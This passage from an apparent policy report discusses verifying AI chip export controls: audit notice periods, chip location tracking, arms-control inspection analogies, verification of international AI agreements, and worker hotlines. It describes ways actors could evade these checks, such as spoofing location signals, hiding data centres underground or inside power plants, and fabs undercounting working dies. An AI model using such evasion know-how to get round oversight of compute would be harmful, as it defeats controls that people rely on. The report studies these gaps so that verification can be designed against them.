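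The inspections could be announced in advance. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not require random dates or short notice, so a buyer could move things before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection does not depend on any. The department could fix this by writing short notice into its rules, and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

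### Whether tracking is feasible and safe

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his story. Its decision three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, because a company is unlikely to impose on its customers something it thinks is impossible. The decision does not show that the software can withstand a serious attempt to deceive it.

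Security is a more lasting objection. Software that reports from inside a data centre gives attackers something else to exploit, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that tracking could create new threats in the name of national security. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, replies that the text expressly does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

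That addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but not of badly written software. Nvidia's software only reads data, and customers can inspect its code, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Infobae (2026) reports that Foster wants to go further, with a bill planned for next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before going online. Such chips would be much less useful to smugglers, but a stolen licensing key or a faulty update could stop legitimate data centres from working.

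The timing method itself reveals only that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, so privacy is less of a problem. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how heavily each chip is working, which a cloud provider might prefer to keep from its supplier.

Tech Policy Press also argues that the burden would fall on responsible companies while smugglers carried on. It is right about false alarms, which would require honest customers to explain every broken or stored chip. But the smugglers in these cases relied on buyers who looked responsible, and it is harder for such buyers to keep thousands of chips reporting from one place than to sign a form.

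### Inspectors at the gate

Arms-control inspectors can limit a host's chance to prepare by giving very little notice. Under agreements that most countries have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its inspectors can ask for access to a location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection. A VAP audit, by comparison, can be scheduled months in advance.

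Even 24 hours' notice leaves enough time to load servers onto a truck. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt with a similar problem by requiring the host to stop moving missiles out of a base once inspectors had named it. A chip seller's contracts could likewise forbid moving servers out of the building between the notice and the visit, and the seller could check the buyer's camera recordings and gate logs afterwards.

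A second method is to station inspectors at a site continuously, so that the host cannot prepare for a particular day. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, checking any vehicle or container large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Permanent monitoring is affordable if there are few gates. Keeping four inspectors on duty at a gate around the clock takes about 17 people working 40-hour weeks. At an assumed $150,000 each, that costs $2.6 million a year. Ansari cites a 2023 figure that fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres. Monitoring one gate at each would cost about $60 million a year. A government could easily afford this, but no single buyer could get the necessary access.

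Processors are harder to monitor than missiles because they are small enough to carry out in a lunch box. Inspectors at a fab would have to compare what went in with what came out, but some dies always fail, and the fab could count working dies among the failures. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies and 42 of them work, but the fab reports only 36. That hides six good dies per wafer, or 60,000 from 10,000 wafers. To prevent this, inspectors would need to retest some of the rejects and watch them being destroyed.

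### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors can accurately verify what has been declared and still miss undeclared work, even at a site they visit regularly. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha to check the material that Iraq had declared, and their counts were broadly in order. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, with work at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

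*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the nuclear inspection system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons in secret, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Under the stronger agreements, inspectors also receive tips from national intelligence agencies and can investigate suspect sites much more easily.

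Baker studied treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. He reports no known major failures by the strongest verification system for each kind. This is encouraging, but he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three attempts and inspectors caught all three, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 37%. The record would also omit any attempt that nobody detected.

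The AI hardware equivalent of Iraq's omitted buildings is a data centre the buyer does not mention or a sub-supplier doing unauthorised work. An inspector can learn where else to look only by using information from outside the declared sites, such as records of imports or electrical equipment purchases.

### Fabs and data centres under an AI agreement

Several researchers have asked whether states could use these methods to verify an agreement limiting AI development. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. They think governments could start this immediately if they allowed access. They would track chips from the fab onwards rather than search for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

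A system that started now could miss hundreds of thousands of smuggled processors that may already be in China. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also describe a way to evade each method a country can use without the other side's permission. Developers could use older or locally made chips, which would not appear in customs data. They could also disguise a data centre's electricity use by putting it inside a power plant, or hide its heat from satellites by building it underground. Wasil and colleagues suggest combining methods so that one covers the weaknesses of another.

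Ansari rates how close each mechanism is to use. He based the ratings on published literature rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Ready now | Labour-intensive, blind between visits |
| Power monitoring | Ready now for rough estimates | Cannot tell AI training from climate simulation |
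| Chip registry | Near-term | Needs reliable identification of each chip |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term | Spoofing |
| Counting computations on the chip | Needs research | Existing counters were not built to resist tampering |
| Training only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The mechanisms near the bottom matter most for verifying what a chip is used for. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. He also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers. Its top level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring, but its designers say the highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

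Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit to check how chips are used by sampling them. Firmware on each chip would regularly save a record of the model it was training, and inspectors would later examine the records from randomly chosen chips. If a forbidden project used 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips, examining 300 would give a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Examining 100 chips a month for three months would give the same chance if the project ran throughout, so longer projects are harder to hide. But inspectors must check that a record is true without learning the company's secrets, and Shavit acknowledges that the protocols for this still need work.

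Researchers agree more about feasibility than their summaries suggest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would require major investment in new infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart think verification would probably be feasible even at short notice, but say most of the approaches they examine need years of research first. Both conclusions depend on political will and on inspectors' access, which can partly make up for missing technology.

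Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as, or less than, what states already accept for nuclear inspections. This assumes that the rules cover only large-scale AI development and that developers can't use ordinary consumer chips to get around them. A commercial buyer has no treaty or intelligence agency to rely on. It can get some of the same access through contracts, but only from companies that want its business.

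### Hotlines and interviews away from the factory

None of these devices can detect an illegal recruitment fee. Workers know what working conditions are like between audits, and a hotline lets them report problems on any day. An outside organisation usually answers the calls or messages and passes the complaint to the buyer or the factory without naming the worker.

Hotlines can work even if most people stay silent. Suppose a campus has 10,000 workers, 500 of whom paid an illegal fee, and each of those 500 has a 1% chance of reporting it. By the sampling formula, the chance that at least one reports it is 99%. At a small supplier with 40 workers, two of whom paid a fee, the chance is 2%. Hotlines are therefore better suited to large assembly plants than to the small makers of cables and brackets further up the chain, where a manager could also guess more easily who had complained.

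The calculation assumes that each worker decides independently whether to call. If they all fear the same manager, or nobody has told them about the hotline, all 500 may keep quiet. Their silence is then not evidence of good conditions, and a large factory with no complaints should worry a buyer. The buyer can learn more by placing test calls and asking workers outside the factory gate whether they know the number.

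A hotline costs little to run, but someone has to investigate every complaint, and careless handling can reveal who called. After what happened to Tang Mingfang at Hengyang, workers have reason to doubt a promise of anonymity. Some may also not want to complain because they expect the buyer to cancel its orders. A buyer could promise to keep ordering while the factory repays fees or corrects wages, and cancel only if the factory retaliates or refuses.

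Large rewards can make reporting more attractive. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their information. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A similar offer could appeal to a warehouse worker who had seen somebody relabelling dummy servers, because 10% of a $100 million fine is far more than a smuggler would normally pay for silence. It would appeal less to factory workers reporting unpaid overtime, because the penalty is often small or nonexistent.

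An interviewer can approach people away from the site instead of waiting for someone to call. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, including claims about chip production. Egels-Zandén's study of toy suppliers took only about 36 hours of conversation, or four hours per factory. Finding people and travelling took longer, but a buyer could still do this at every server assembler it uses.

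The main weakness is that the workers who agree to talk, about half in that study, may be unusually angry or unusually brave. Interviewers can reduce this bias by visiting several dormitories, bus stops and canteens on different days, and by asking about facts that colleagues can confirm, such as when the last shift ended. They should also avoid asking the factory for a list of names, because managers would then know whom to coach. These precautions would not make interviews safe in Xinjiang.
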